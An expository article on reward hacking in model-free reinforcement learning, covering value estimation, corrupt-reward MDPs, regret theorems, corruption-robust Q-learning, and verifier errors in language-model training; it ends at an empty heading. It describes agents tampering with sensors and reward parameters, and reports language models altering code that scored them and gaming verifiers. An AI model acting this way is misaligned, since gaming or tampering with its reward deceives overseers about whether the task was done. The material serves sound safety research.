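# Reward hacking in model-free reinforcement learning from sampled episodes

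## Values learned from sampled episodes and rewards that can be exploited

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and a learning rule adjusts its behaviour to increase the total of future rewards. Designers choose the reward to represent a task they want done. Reward hacking occurs when the agent gains reward without doing the task, or while setting it back. The agents discussed here are model-free, meaning they learn what their actions are worth from the rewards of past episodes, without predicting the world's next state.

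### States, returns and averages

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modeled as Markov decision processes. At each time step the world is in a state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. The agent then receives a reward $r$ and the world moves to a next state $s'$, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. In an episodic task, the interaction ends at a terminal state and then starts again. An episode could be a game of blackjack or a single conversation with a chatbot.

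The return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode at step $T$:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. With $\gamma = 1$, the return is the plain sum of the rewards.

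Value is the expected return. $V_\pi(s)$ is the value of a state under the policy $\pi$, and $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Both depend on the policy, just as the value of a chess opening depends on whether a grandmaster or a beginner plays the rest of the game.

The agent cannot compute these expectations, because it does not know the probabilities. The most direct remedy is to average what actually happened. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, give this approach a chapter of its own, *Monte Carlo Methods*. The Monte Carlo estimate of an action's value is

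$$\hat Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{N(s,a)} \sum_{i=1}^{N(s,a)} G^{(i)}$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the number of episodes in which the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, and $G^{(i)}$ is the return that followed the first time it did so in the $i$-th of them. An agent need not store the old returns. After each episode it can move the estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the new return:

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \hat Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,G - \hat Q(s,a)\,]$$

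Setting $\eta = 1/N(s,a)$ reproduces the average exactly, while a constant $\eta$ gives recent episodes more weight than old ones.

Sutton and Barto illustrate the method with a blackjack player who stops at 20 or 21 and otherwise takes another card. The reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and the player makes decisions in 200 distinct states. Simulating games is much easier than working out the probability of winning from each state by hand. After 500,000 simulated games, the averages are very close to the true values. Earlier on, they are less accurate for hands with an ace that can count as 11, because such hands are less common. For a fixed policy, the law of large numbers guarantees that the averages converge to the true values. The typical error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the number of returns $n$, so halving it takes four times as many returns.

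The agent improves its behaviour by updating its estimates after an episode, shifting its policy towards the actions with the highest estimates, and playing again. Sutton and Barto point out that the return following an early action depends on later actions in the same episode, which the agent is still learning to choose. The value it is trying to estimate for the early action therefore changes as it learns.

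If the agent never takes an action, it has no returns to average for that action, so experience cannot correct its value estimate. The agent therefore needs to explore to some extent. Under the common $\epsilon$-greedy policy, it usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability $\epsilon$ it takes a random action. Coverage means that the agent samples every relevant state and action often enough to evaluate it.

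### Other uses of a sample, and planning

Monte Carlo learning has to wait for the end of the episode. Other model-free rules start from the same raw material but use it differently. Sarsa updates after every step, using the reward $r$, the next state $s'$ and the next action $a'$ that the agent's own policy selects there:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma Q(s',a')\,]$$

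Q-learning replaces the estimate for that next action with the highest estimate available in the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,]$$

Sarsa and Q-learning both bootstrap, meaning they update one value estimate from another instead of waiting for the full return. Sarsa is on-policy, which means it learns about the policy that produced the data. Q-learning is off-policy. It learns about the policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated value, even if the agent acted differently, so it can use data from older policies or from another system's logs.

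Policy-gradient methods can do without value estimates altogether. REINFORCE, the basic version, adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the policy directly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes the action $a_t$ more probable. A positive return moves the policy's parameters in that direction, and a larger return moves them further.

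A planning agent compares courses of action before taking any of them. For that it needs a model, which Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, define as knowledge of the transition probabilities and of the reward function. In the simplest case the agent looks one step ahead and picks

$$\arg\max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

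The sum runs over every possible next state. None of the model-free rules above contains $p(s' \mid s,a)$; they use only the next state that occurred. This is also why Monte Carlo learners estimate the values of actions. An agent with a model can act on state values alone, because it can look ahead to see which state each action leads to.

A method called "Monte Carlo" can be either model-free or a planning method. Monte Carlo tree search, which helped the program AlphaGo beat top human players at Go, averages sampled outcomes as model-free Monte Carlo methods do, but it is a planning method because it draws those outcomes from a model before choosing a move. An agent that trains in a simulator is still model-free if its learning rule receives only the episodes the simulator produces and never queries the simulator to compare possible actions.

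A learned value function predicts a single number, the return under some policy. Because it makes a prediction, a commenter on *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a forum post about the vocabulary of reward hacking, is partly right to call it "strictly speaking a model, just a very crude one". But many different futures have the same return. An estimate of 5 might reflect five useful jobs or one trick with a sensor, and the estimate alone doesn't show which. If somebody corrects the reward function, the agent can't work out new values from the old ones and has to learn them again from experience with the corrected rewards. A planner with a model of the transitions can rescore the same predicted futures instead. Murphy counts this among the advantages of planning at decision time, because designers can train the model on data without rewards and then use it to optimise any reward function.

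Murphy qualifies the term "model-free" by citing a proof that an agent capable of learning to reach any multi-step goal must have implicitly learned a model of the world. The proof does not apply to an agent that has learned values for only one reward function, so it is reasonable to keep calling that agent model-free.

### Observed reward and true reward

All of these rules treat the reward as correct. The standard theory assumes that the designer can assign a reward to each state so that maximising the rewards received completes the task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) question this assumption in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, where they distinguish the reward that would encourage the intended task from the reward the agent receives. From here on, the true reward is the one that reflects what the designers want, which the agent does not see.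 The observed reward is the number the agent receives and learns from. The reward channel is everything that produces and delivers the observed reward: sensors, the reward function, human feedback and the code that connects them. Every return $G$ in the formulas above is a sum of observed rewards. Earlier work by Everitt and others formalised this distinction as the corrupt-reward Markov decision process.

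Reward hacking is gaining observed reward in a way that lowers true reward or fails to earn it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) trace it to two sources, reward gaming and reward tampering.

In reward gaming, an agent exploits a flaw in the reward function without tampering with the reward channel. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near the starting point, collecting reward on the part of each lap when it was heading towards the goal.

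Reward tampering changes the reward function, its inputs or the feedback that trains it. Everitt and colleagues show tampering with the function in a small grid world where the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there. Two parameters, each either +1 or −1, set the observed reward per diamond and per rock. Their initial values are wrong and reward the agent for rocks, but visiting the user's square corrects them. The agent can also flip each parameter's sign by stepping on that parameter's square. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both parameters to +1 and pushes both rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

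In a variant of the same world, the reward function stays fixed and the agent tampers with the function's inputs. The reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the agent's view of the goal area, which covers only four squares. By visiting a special square, the agent can add a fake diamond to the view, like taping a picture to a camera lens. The agent gets the highest observed reward by filling all four squares with fakes and then going to the goal area, even if no real diamond ever gets there.

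Both grid worlds are artificial and were built to make the incentive visible. In 2018, Leike and colleagues cited a real precedent, a bug in *Super Mario World* that lets a player execute arbitrary code from inside the game and could in theory let an agent increase its own score. They called such examples "somewhat contrived" and left open whether tampering would matter in practice. By 2025, the evaluation organisation METR was reporting that recent language models had altered the code that scored them while working on software tasks.

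The line between gaming and tampering is not firm. Everitt and colleagues classify tampering with inputs as a kind of gaming, because the reward function stays intact and only receives false information, while Leike and colleagues classify interference with the observations as tampering. Tampering with the function is also hard to define, because a plain Markov decision process does not mark any part of the world as "the reward function". The parameter squares in the grid count as one only because the designers regard them that way. A model-free learning rule receives a state, an action, a numerical reward and a next state from any exploit, whatever the designers would call it.

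Authors also use these terms differently. The post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* uses "reward hacking" as another name for gaming, which it treats as separate from tampering. It uses "wireheading" narrowly, for interfering directly with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm. The word recalls experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. Everitt and colleagues report a wider use of "wireheading", for tampering with the reward function's code or its output, and one commenter on the post would extend it to tampering with inputs too. Below, "reward hacking" is always the general term, and "wireheading" is not used. Tampering with inputs counts as tampering, and overwriting the reward function's output counts as tampering with the function.

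### The sensor example

A small decision problem is enough to compare the learners. A machine's observed reward comes from a sensor that checks its work. At the start of each episode, the machine can do the work or go to the sensor. Once there, it can leave the sensor alone or cover it, and a covered sensor gives a far better reading than doing the work ever does.

| State | Action | Observed reward | True reward | What follows |
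|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Work | 1 | 1 | The episode ends |
| Start | Approach | 0 | 0 | The agent is at the sensor |
| Sensor | Leave | 0 | 0 | The episode ends |
| Sensor | Cover | 5 | 0 | The episode ends |

Returns are undiscounted sums of rewards ($\gamma = 1$). Covering the sensor tampers with the inputs to the reward function. It resembles a hypothetical case from Everitt and colleagues, in which a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to have reached its destination and stops driving. The arithmetic would be the same for any other kind of reward hacking.

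Working maximizes true reward, with a return of 1, but approaching the sensor and then covering it maximizes observed reward, with a return of 5. Approach gives no immediate reward. Its observed value is 5 under a policy that always covers the sensor and 0 under one that never does, so a learner's estimate for Approach has to account for what happens a step later.

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. Covering the sensor meets both conditions, but this doesn't show that a learning system could find the exploit. To argue that it could, they observe that people can see how tampering would bring in reward, and that a sufficiently advanced learner could do the same. But a model-free learner can't foresee the results of its actions in this way. If it keeps a separate estimate for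 each state and action, its estimate for Cover stays at its initial value until some episode in its data contains that action. Whether the agent comes to prefer Approach to Work therefore depends on how it learns and what it has experienced, not only on 5 being more than 1.

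## What averaging does to a corrupted reward

Suppose the machine with the sensor has tried all its actions many times and has covered the sensor in many of its episodes. Its averages converge as usual, but to the observed value rather than the true one.

### More episodes remove noise but not bias

Let $r_i$ be the observed reward at step $i$, as before, and let a dot mark its true counterpart, $\dot r_i$. Each observed return equals the true return plus the differences between observed and true reward along the way. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the Monte Carlo estimate therefore converges to

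$$\dot Q_\pi(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,(r_i-\dot r_i)\;\Big|\; s_t=s,\ a_t=a\Big]$$

where $\dot Q_\pi$ is the true value. The expectation on the right is the bias, $B$. An estimate from $n$ episodes also contains noise, the sampling error of typical size $\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the return. The expected squared error is

$$B^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

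and only the noise term shrinks as $n$ grows.

Suppose the machine covers the sensor half the time once it gets there. The return after Approach is then 5 or 0 with equal probability, so its average tends to 2.5, while the true value is 0. The standard deviation is also 2.5, so the standard error falls from 0.25 after 100 episodes to 0.025 after 10,000, but the bias stays at 2.5. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 2 to 3 after 100 episodes and from about 2.45 to 2.55 after 10,000. Neither contains the true value, because more data narrows the interval without reducing the bias.

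A bias that adds the same amount to the estimate for every action in a state doesn't change the agent's choice, because the agent only compares actions. Here, though, only the estimate for Approach is biased. It is 2.5 when the true value is 0, while the estimate for Work is correct at 1, so the agent prefers Approach.

Rules that bootstrap have the same problem. In *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, Maity and Mitra (2024) studied Q-learning when an adversary can, with a small probability $\varepsilon$, replace each reward with any number. Their learner receives a fresh sample for every state and action at every iteration, so exploration is not an issue. They proved that, if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the estimates converge with probability 1 to the optimal values of a decision problem that has the same states and transitions but uses the expected observed reward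 in place of the true one. The proof is only a few lines long because the learner is running ordinary Q-learning on this altered problem.

A small $\varepsilon$ does not guarantee a small error either. In an example from the same paper, one action has a true reward of $d$ and another has a true reward of $-d$. If $d = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the adversary can replace one reading in a hundred with −299 for the good action and +299 for the bad one. The good action's average reward becomes 0.99 − 2.99 = −2, and the bad action's becomes +2. The learner then prefers the bad action, and larger false readings would widen the gap without limit.

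### The corrupt reward Markov decision process

Maity and Mitra's adversary strikes at random moments. A covered sensor is different, because it gives a false reading every time. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, introduced a model for errors of this kind, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, or CRMDP. It consists of

$$\mu = \langle \mathcal S, \mathcal A, \mathcal R, p, \dot R, C\rangle$$

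The first four entries are the states, actions, possible rewards and transition probabilities of an ordinary Markov decision process, with rewards between 0 and 1. $\dot R(s)$ is the true reward in state $s$. The new element is the corruption function $C$, which turns the true reward in each state into the observed one:

$$R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

$C_s$ may leave the reward unchanged in most states. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1 there. In another, which Amodei and Clark described in 2016, a boat-racing agent circles in a lagoon hitting the same targets and loses every race. $C_s$ raises the reward along that loop. The model covers both gaming and tampering because it specifies only where the observed reward differs from the true one and by how much.

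Because $C$ is a fixed function of the state, every visit to the shower gives the same false reward. The readings don't vary, so the agent can't detect the fault from them, and if anything the shower looks like an unusually reliable source of reward.

The agent does not know which CRMDP it is in, only that it belongs to some class $\mathcal M$. Everitt and colleagues measure its performance by regret, the true reward it loses by not knowing:

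$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi,t) = \max_{\pi'} \dot G_t(\mu,\pi') - \dot G_t(\mu,\pi)$$

where $\dot G_t(\mu,\pi)$ is the expected total of true rewards over $t$ steps. The worst-case regret of a policy is its regret in whichever member of $\mathcal M$ is worst for it. A policy in this setting is a complete learning procedure, because it can base each action on everything the agent has observed so far.

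### Mirrored worlds and the no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. Everitt and colleagues proved that every policy, including any learning procedure, then has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world $\mu$ with a mirror image $\mu^-$, in which every true reward is turned upside down and the corruption function is adjusted to hide the change:

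$$\dot R^-(s) = 1-\dot R(s), \qquad C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$$

The observed reward in the mirrored world is $C_s(1-(1-\dot R(s)))$, which is just $C_s(\dot R(s))$. An agent sees exactly the same thing in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards at each step add up to 1 across the pair, and over $t$ steps they add up to $t$:

$$\dot G_t(\mu,\pi) + \dot G_t(\mu^-,\pi) = t$$

Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest true totals that any policy can get in $\mu$. A policy that does as badly as possible in $\mu$ does as well as possible in the mirror, so the highest total there is $t-m$. Now add the regrets of a single policy in the two worlds:

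$$[M - \dot G_t(\mu,\pi)] + [(t-m) - \dot G_t(\mu^-,\pi)] = M - m$$

If two numbers add up to $M-m$, at least one of them is at least $(M-m)/2$. The regret of the worst policy in $\mu$ is $M-m$. Choosing the $\mu$ with the largest $M-m$ completes the proof.

In an example with made-up numbers, the robot can spend its time in the kitchen, where it observes a reward of 0.8, or in the shower, where it observes 1. In one possible world, the true reward is 0.8 in the kitchen and 0 in the shower. In the other, it is 0.2 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. If the robot spends a fraction $x$ of its time in the shower, it loses $0.8x$ per step in the first world and $0.8(1-x)$ in the second. Splitting its time evenly limits the loss to 0.4 in either world, compared with a maximum of 0.8, and no other split has a better worst case.

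The result depends on how little the agent knows about the true reward, not on averaging, so it would hold equally for an agent with a perfect model of the transitions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar theorem, without a corruption function, that if the set of candidate true reward functions is rich enough, every policy loses at least half of the attainable value under some candidate.

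Everitt and colleagues call their theorem unsurprising. If no form of corruption is ruled out, observed reward carries no information about true reward, so any guarantee has to start from an assumption about how the two are related.

### A few corrupt states in an easy environment

The obvious assumption is that most observed rewards are correct. Everitt and colleagues divide the states into safe ones, where the observed reward is certainly correct, and risky ones, of which at most $q$ are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can get from any state to any other and can stay in any state. High true rewards are common too, with at least half of the risky states having a true reward of at least 1/2, at least a tenth having one of at least 0.9, and so on.

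Even so, they proved that for any $q$ of two or more there are classes of such environments in which the regret per step approaches

$$1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal S^{\text{risky}}|}$$

where $|\mathcal S^{\text{risky}}|$ is the number of risky states. With ten risky states that is 0.9, on a scale where the largest possible loss is 1. More risky states make it worse, even if only two of them are corrupt. (In the shorter conference version, Everitt and colleagues print the bound with the number of all states instead. The full proof gives the form above.)

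The construction is simple enough to write out for ten states. The agent can move from any state to any other in one step.

| State | Observed reward | True reward if all readings are right | True reward if two readings are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 to 9 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

An agent that maximises observed reward explores, finds state 10 and stays there. If all the readings are right, it loses nothing from then on. If the readings in states 1 and 10 are wrong, it gets a true reward of 0.1 per step, while an informed agent would stay in state 1 and get 1. The agent can't distinguish the two cases because it observes the same rewards in both. Tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate for each state and action, converges to this behaviour, so the theorem applies to the model-free learners of the previous section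 once they have explored thoroughly.

Most of the loss comes from the falsely high reading. If state 1 really were worth 0.1, the informed agent would go to state 9 and the loss would be 0.8 per step. The falsely low reading causes the rest of the loss by hiding the best state. It also keeps the example consistent with the assumption that high true rewards are common.

The theorem also applies, less obviously, to an agent that tries to allow for corruption. Everitt and colleagues consider a Bayesian agent, which starts with a probability for every world in the class, updates those probabilities on what it observes and maximises expected *true* reward. This agent treats a high reading only as evidence. But the ten readings are all the evidence it will ever get, and it must then choose a state. If its prior implies that high readings are reliable, it goes to state 10. If its prior implies that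 perfect scores are probably corrupt, it might go to state 9, and it then does badly in a world where the true reward is 0.1 in state 9 and 1 in state 1. Whichever state the agent chooses, the class contains a world where that choice is wrong.

This part of the theorem requires a prior under which, in at least one world, the agent strictly prefers some state once it has seen every reading. Almost all priors meet this condition, though some very uniform ones do not.

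### States that only report on themselves

The agent can't use the eight correct readings to identify the two wrong ones, because in ordinary reinforcement learning it learns a state's reward only by being in that state. Everitt and colleagues call such states self-observing. If the observed reward in a state is far above the true one, experience in other states gives the agent no evidence of the error.

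They give a minimal case with two states, where each reward is either 0 or 1 and at most one state is corrupt. The agent observes 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. Since at most one reading is wrong, three possibilities remain: both readings are right, state 1 is corrupt and both states are truly worth 1, or state 2 is corrupt and both are truly worth 0. Further visits return the same two rewards, so they can't rule out any of the three.

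Averaging returns is like reading a single thermometer a thousand times. It averages out the flicker in the display but won't reveal that the thermometer reads ten degrees too high. A second thermometer in the same room would reveal the error. The estimate for Approach combines rewards from several states, but none of those rewards is a second measurement of what covering the sensor is worth. The agent would need evidence about a state that it can collect from other states, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback.

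### How likely is the worst case?

The high-regret theorem shows that some world in some class is very bad for the agent, but not how probable that world is. If designers think there is a one in a hundred chance that the readings in states 1 and 10 are wrong as in the table, the expected loss is 0.009 per step, which many of them would accept. The easy environment is also artificial. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that, outside toy problems, an agent usually cannot stay in a state of its choice. They assumed that it could partly to strengthen the negative result, by showing that the agent can have high regret even in a very convenient environment.

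A better reason to take the worst case seriously is that an agent that maximises observed reward prefers whichever state has the highest reading. A large positive error therefore attracts it whether the error is accidental or placed by an adversary. Suppose each state independently has a one in a thousand chance of a fault that lifts its reading above every accurate reading. An agent that explores ten states has about a 1% chance of finding such a fault, and one that explores a thousand has a 63% chance. Once the agent finds a faulty state, it stays there.

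Other assumptions can give the agent some of the missing evidence. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) assumes that true reward changes only gradually between neighbouring states. A corrupt reading then stands out as a spike, and the readings around it limit what the true reward there could be. The agent can use those limits to calculate an upper bound on its regret. However, somebody has to supply a measure of distance between states, and the true reward has to change gradually with that distance. An exploit that raised readings smoothly over a whole region would produce no spike.

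### Corruption that strikes at random

A second line of theory keeps the states self-observing but assumes that most visits to each state give an uncorrupted reward. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) assumes that each reward is corrupted with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ below one half, independently of the past. A corrupted reward can take any value. The learner sees one state and action at a time, as in ordinary Q-learning.

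Their algorithm stores the rewards it has received for each state and action and uses a trimmed mean in place of the latest reward. Half of the stored rewards set an upper and a lower cut-off, and the mean comes from the other half with the extremes removed. The error in the estimated values then falls roughly as $1/\sqrt T$ in the number of samples $T$, as it does for Q-learning with clean rewards, until it reaches a floor proportional to

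$$\frac{\tilde\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{\lambda_{\min}(1-\gamma)}$$

Here $\tilde\sigma$ bounds the size and spread of the true rewards, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the share of samples that go to the least-visited state-action pair. The error floor does not depend on the size of the false rewards, so it is the same for ±299, which overturned plain Q-learning, as for ±3,000. But the floor grows with the square root of the share of rewards that are corrupted, so cutting that share from 4% to 1% only halves the floor.

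No algorithm can remove the floor unless the true rewards are deterministic. Maity and Mitra construct two decision problems with different optimal values, and an adversary for each, such that the corrupted observations have the same distribution in both. The learner therefore can't tell which problem it faces, much as an agent can't tell a CRMDP from its mirror image. If the true rewards are deterministic, all the honest rewards for a given state and action are identical, and since they are in the majority, the median equals the true reward.

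*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) extends the theory to an adversary that can also falsify the next state the learner sees. Its algorithm collects a large batch of samples before each update, which makes the updates less noisy. When only rewards are corrupt, $\lambda_{\min}$ drops out of the corruption term, so rarely visited actions no longer amplify the effect of the corruption, but an error that depends on $\varepsilon$ remains.

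This is real progress on faulty sensors and unreliable human raters, but it does little about the machine that covers the sensor. The guarantees hold only if most rewards for each state and action are uncorrupted. Covering the sensor gives a false reading every time, so $\varepsilon$ is 1 for that action. Every stored reward is 5, so the trimmed mean and the median are both 5.

*Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) models corruption as a total amount instead of a probability. For episodic tasks, its regret bound includes a term that grows with the total corruption across all episodes. This is reassuring when faults are occasional, but an agent that has learned an exploit meets the corruption in every episode. The total then grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and the bound allows a constant loss in each.

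### Random and systematic errors in trained language models

Researchers can now test the contrast between random and state-dependent errors in language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program called a verifier checks each of the model's answers, for instance to a maths problem, and awards 1 or 0. Training usually uses a policy-gradient method, which compares several answers to the same question and makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. These systems also respond to the average observed reward of each kind of answer, even though they keep no table of values.

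Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of verifier errors. Let $\rho^+$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ the probability that it rejects a right one. If the errors are random, the expected observed reward is $\rho^+$ for a wrong answer and $1-\rho^-$ for a right one, a difference of

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

With both error rates at 0.2, wrong answers receive an average reward of 0.2, right answers receive 0.8, and $J$ is 0.6. These averages are biased, but the bias is the same for all wrong answers, so right answers still have the higher average as long as $J$ is positive. In one surveyed experiment, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% after training on clean rewards.

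*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) compares random and systematic errors by adding both to an otherwise perfect verifier. The task was arithmetic such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate random noise slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. For the systematic errors, the verifier accepted any answer containing a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy was 85.6% with a clean verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". In the "python" runs, the model learned to write something resembling Python code followed by an arbitrary number.

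The verifier's error rate before training was a poor predictor of how well training went. Egashira and colleagues also tried a verifier that accepted wrong answers if they were close enough to the right one, on either side. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly everything, which left the model with little to learn from, and accuracy levelled off. They then restricted the tolerance to one side of the right answer. This verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers at the start, yet training went worse, particularly for one of the two models, probably because it pushed the model steadily towards overestimating or underestimating. In the theories above, too, the harm depends on more than the error rate. Ten risky states with two false readings can make an agent lose nearly all the true reward it could have earned, while a Q-learner with a trimmed mean can tolerate a false reward on one visit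 in ten to every state.

Systematic errors don't always ruin training, though. The tests supplied with MBPP, a set of programming exercises, accept some programs that stricter tests reject. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, training against these tests inflated the observed reward but left accuracy on held-out problems unchanged, and the false acceptances did not increase over 800 steps. By contrast, when a verifier for logic puzzles checked only whether a model had labelled the examples correctly, models began listing the labels instead of finding the rule behind them, and from about step 250 the observed reward diverged from the true reward.

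Random noise is not always benign either. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed when researchers flipped 30% of the rewards, even though $J$ was still 0.4. The evidence also comes from a narrow range of systems. Of the 46 surveyed studies that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and Egashira and colleagues tested planted errors on a single arithmetic task.

Gupta and Joshi consider the lack of theory the largest gap in the field. No equivalent of the mathematics of random errors exists for errors that a model can learn to trigger, and they suggest starting from the CRMDP results. Those results describe an agent that has already visited every state. The leaky tests and the logic puzzles both had systematic errors from the first step, but they differed in whether training made the models trigger those errors more often.

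## How an exploit is found and reinforced

In practice, an agent tries only a small fraction of its possible behaviors, so an exploit can be reinforced only after it occurs in a sampled episode. The update rule then determines how many repetitions it takes before the agent is more likely to use the exploit than to do the task.

### How often the agent tries it

The standard convergence proof for tabular Q-learning assumes that the agent takes every action in every state infinitely often. Under that assumption, the machine with the sensor is certain to cover it sooner or later, and its estimates are certain to end up favouring Approach over Work. Real training stops after a finite number of episodes. If each episode independently contains the exploit with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ episodes contains it is

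$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an exploit occurs in each episode with probability $p = 0.001$, the chance of seeing it at least once is 63% after 1,000 episodes and 95% after 3,000. Designers who watch 1,000 test episodes have a 37% chance of missing it. A training run of 100,000 episodes would contain about 100 examples of it for the agent to learn from.

For an $\epsilon$-greedy agent, $p$ depends on the current estimates. Suppose the machine's estimates are 1 for Work and 0 for every other action, and it explores with $\epsilon = 0.1$. It acts at random at the start of 10% of episodes, and half of those random choices are Approach, so it reaches the sensor in 5% of episodes. Leave and Cover have equal estimates, so it picks each half the time and covers the sensor in 2.5% of episodes. If its estimate for Leave were slightly higher, it would need another random choice to cover the sensor, and the rate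 would drop to 0.25%. An exploit that required four choices in a row, each with a 5% chance, would turn up about once in 160,000 episodes. With $\epsilon = 0$, the machine would never go to the sensor.

Random exploration is therefore good at finding short exploits and very bad at finding long ones. The code-execution bug in *Super Mario World* takes a long and exact sequence of inputs, which random button-pressing would practically never produce. Designers sometimes encourage exploration by setting every initial estimate far above any realistic return. Each action then returns less than its estimate, so the agent moves on to another, which also leads it to the sensor.

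A language model starts reinforcement learning with a policy it learned from text, so it doesn't explore by choosing evenly among words. Choosing that way would almost never produce a line of code that makes a test pass automatically, but a model trained on a lot of code might write one within its first few thousand answers. For such a model, $p$ depends mostly on earlier training.

### From one reward to a preference

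The earlier machine values Work at 1 and everything else at 0. The table shows how many episodes with the exploit it takes for the machine's estimate for Approach to pass 1.

| Update rule | Step size $\eta$ | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, plain average, no earlier visits | $1/N$ | 1 |
| Monte Carlo, plain average, after 20 returns of 0 | $1/N$ | 6 |
| Monte Carlo | 0.5 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo | 0.1 | 3 |
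| One-step Q-learning | 0.5 | 2 |
| One-step Q-learning | 0.1 | 9 |

The 20 returns of 0 come from earlier visits when the machine left the sensor alone. Five returns of 5 bring the plain average to 25/25 = 1, and a sixth brings it to 30/26, or about 1.15.

With a constant step size of 0.5, a single Monte Carlo return of 5 raises the estimates for both Approach and Cover from 0 to 2.5. These are now the greedy actions, so with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the machine goes to the sensor and covers it in about 90% of episodes, up from 2.5%.

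One-step Q-learning is slower because it updates Approach before the machine has covered the sensor. In the first episode, the target for Approach is 0, the best estimate then available at the sensor, and only the estimate for Cover rises, to 2.5. The next time the machine takes Approach, the target is 2.5 and the estimate for Approach becomes 1.25, whether or not the machine then covers the sensor. The machine still takes Approach in only 5% of episodes, so this update comes 20 episodes later on average. Longer exploits take longer to learn because the reward moves back one step at a time.

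For an on-policy learner, the value of Approach depends on how often the machine covers the sensor once it is there. If it does so with probability $c$, Approach is worth $5c$, which exceeds 1 only when $c$ is above 20%. For an $\epsilon$-greedy agent, $c$ rises above 20% as soon as Cover has the highest estimate at the sensor. A policy-gradient learner changes its probabilities gradually, so it may stop visiting the sensor before $c$ reaches 20%.

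To see how, let $u$ be the probability of Approach and give the policy one adjustable parameter for each of the two choices, so that each probability is a logistic function of its own parameter. The expected return is $(1-u) + 5uc$. On average, the REINFORCE update then changes the two parameters in proportion to

$$u(1-u)(5c-1) \quad\text{for Approach}, \qquad 5u\,c(1-c) \quad\text{for Cover}$$

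The change for Cover is always positive. The change for Approach is negative while $c$ is below 20%, because going to the sensor then earns less on average than working. Suppose the machine starts with $u = 0.5$ and follows these average updates in very small steps. If $c$ starts at 10%, Approach falls only to about 45% before $c$ reaches 20%. Both probabilities then rise, and the exploit becomes the dominant behavior. If $c$ starts at 1%, Approach falls below one in a million before $c$ reaches 20%, so the machine almost never goes back to the exploit, even though it is just as profitable as in the first case.

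### Rewards compared within a group

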